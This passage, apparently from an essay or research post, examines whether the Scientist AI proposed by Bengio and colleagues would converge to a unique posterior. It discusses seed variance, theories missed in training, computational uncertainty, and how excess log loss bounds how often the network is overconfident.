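The same reasoning applies to ordinary classifiers, since log loss has a unique optimum for them too. In Lakshminarayanan's ImageNet experiment, an ensemble of ten networks had a log loss 0.17 nats lower than that of a single network. If that network was typical, the members had an average excess loss of at least 0.17 nats. With e = 0.17, the bound allows very large differences between seeds, up to an RMS total variation of 0.58. However, an ordinary classifier has to learn from a limited set of labelled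 images, whereas a PFN can train on unlimited new simulated data.

### The convergence claim for Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base part of a proposal for safer AI on convergence to a unique posterior. Their Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. One component would generate causal theories in approximate proportion to their posterior probability, and a second, the inference machine, would answer questions by averaging over those theories. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the system might assign a probability of 0.05.

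The proposal calls for a neural network that represents a distribution over causal theories, rather than a distribution over neural networks. Its training objective would have a single optimal solution, and more computing power would bring the network closer to it. The researchers expect computation to be the only limit on this approach, because the system can generate its own training examples. They describe the guarantee as asymptotic and acknowledge that unexpected behaviour is still possible with finite computation.

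The bound implies that if more computation drives the excess loss to zero, networks from all seeds must converge to the same answers on the questions that training covers. But training may not reach the optimum, even when there is only one. Miller and Blume's logistic regression also had a single best solution, but its risk estimates varied between runs when they trained it on small random batches.

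The objective also has no unique answer when a question's condition contradicts what the system already treats as certain. A conditional probability is the probability that the claim and the condition are both true, divided by the probability of the condition. In this case both probabilities are zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to exclude such questions.

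#### Theories that training never finds

A harder problem is that the system may overlook good theories. A PFN learns from samples that the prior generates in the right proportions. The methods suggested for Scientist AI instead score each theory by its prior probability times how well it predicts the data. The ratio of two scores gives the relative probability of the two theories, but converting a score into a probability requires dividing by the total over all theories, and there are too many theories to calculate that total.

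Suppose three theories, A, B and C, have scores of 3, 1 and 4, so their posterior probabilities are 37.5%, 12.5% and 50%. A network that has found only A and B may assign them 75% and 25%. This ratio is correct, so checking those two theories reveals no error. A network trained from another seed that has found only A and C may assign them 43% and 57%. The total variation distance between the two networks' outputs is 0.57, although each network passes every check on the theories it has found. The loss in the bound averages over the true posterior, so it would reveal both errors, but it cannot be measured during either training run.

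Bengio's group recognise this risk and compare the problem to trying to find every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. This would keep it from missing known theories, but it could still miss better ones that nobody has proposed.

Limited computation may also distort the scores. The inference machine would help to estimate how well each theory predicts the data, and it may underestimate the fit of theories that take a lot of computation to evaluate. Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum physics, whose equations require too much computation to apply to large molecules, so the system would favour approximate theories from chemistry. They see this partly as an advantage, since scientists do the same. However, two runs with different approximation errors could be trained towards somewhat different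 posteriors.

They call the remaining error "computational uncertainty" because more computation could reduce it without new data. They propose estimating confidence intervals around the network's probabilities and making safety thresholds stricter where the intervals are wide.

#### Convergence as an assumption

In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state the conditions more precisely. They require the posterior to be the only minimiser of the training objective. They assume, but do not prove, that the trained network converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask it, and they leave the size of the approximation error at a given level of computation to future work. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case that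 rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues derive from the convergence assumption that unjustified confidence becomes rare with enough training. In one version of their definition, the network fails if it outputs more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They don't tie this result to a particular loss. With log loss, each failure adds at least 0.021 nats of excess loss on that question, the KL divergence between 90% and 95%. A network with an average excess loss of 0.02 nats could therefore fail on up to 97% of questions. Guaranteeing failures on at most 1% of questions would require an average excess loss of about 0.0002 nats or less.

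Even that figure applies only if the questions in use have the same distribution as those in training. The researchers acknowledge that a network may remain overconfident on rare questions. They also require safety-relevant questions to receive at least a fixed share of the weight in training. If that share is 1%, the average excess loss on those questions could be up to 100 times the overall figure, raising 0.0002 back to 0.02.

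The paper allows for networks that are equally far from the optimum but behave differently. It groups networks into bands of similar loss and proposes training from independent random starts to look for dangerous ones within a band. The same runs could also test the convergence assumption, because any differences between the trained networks' outputs would put a lower bound on the remaining excess loss.
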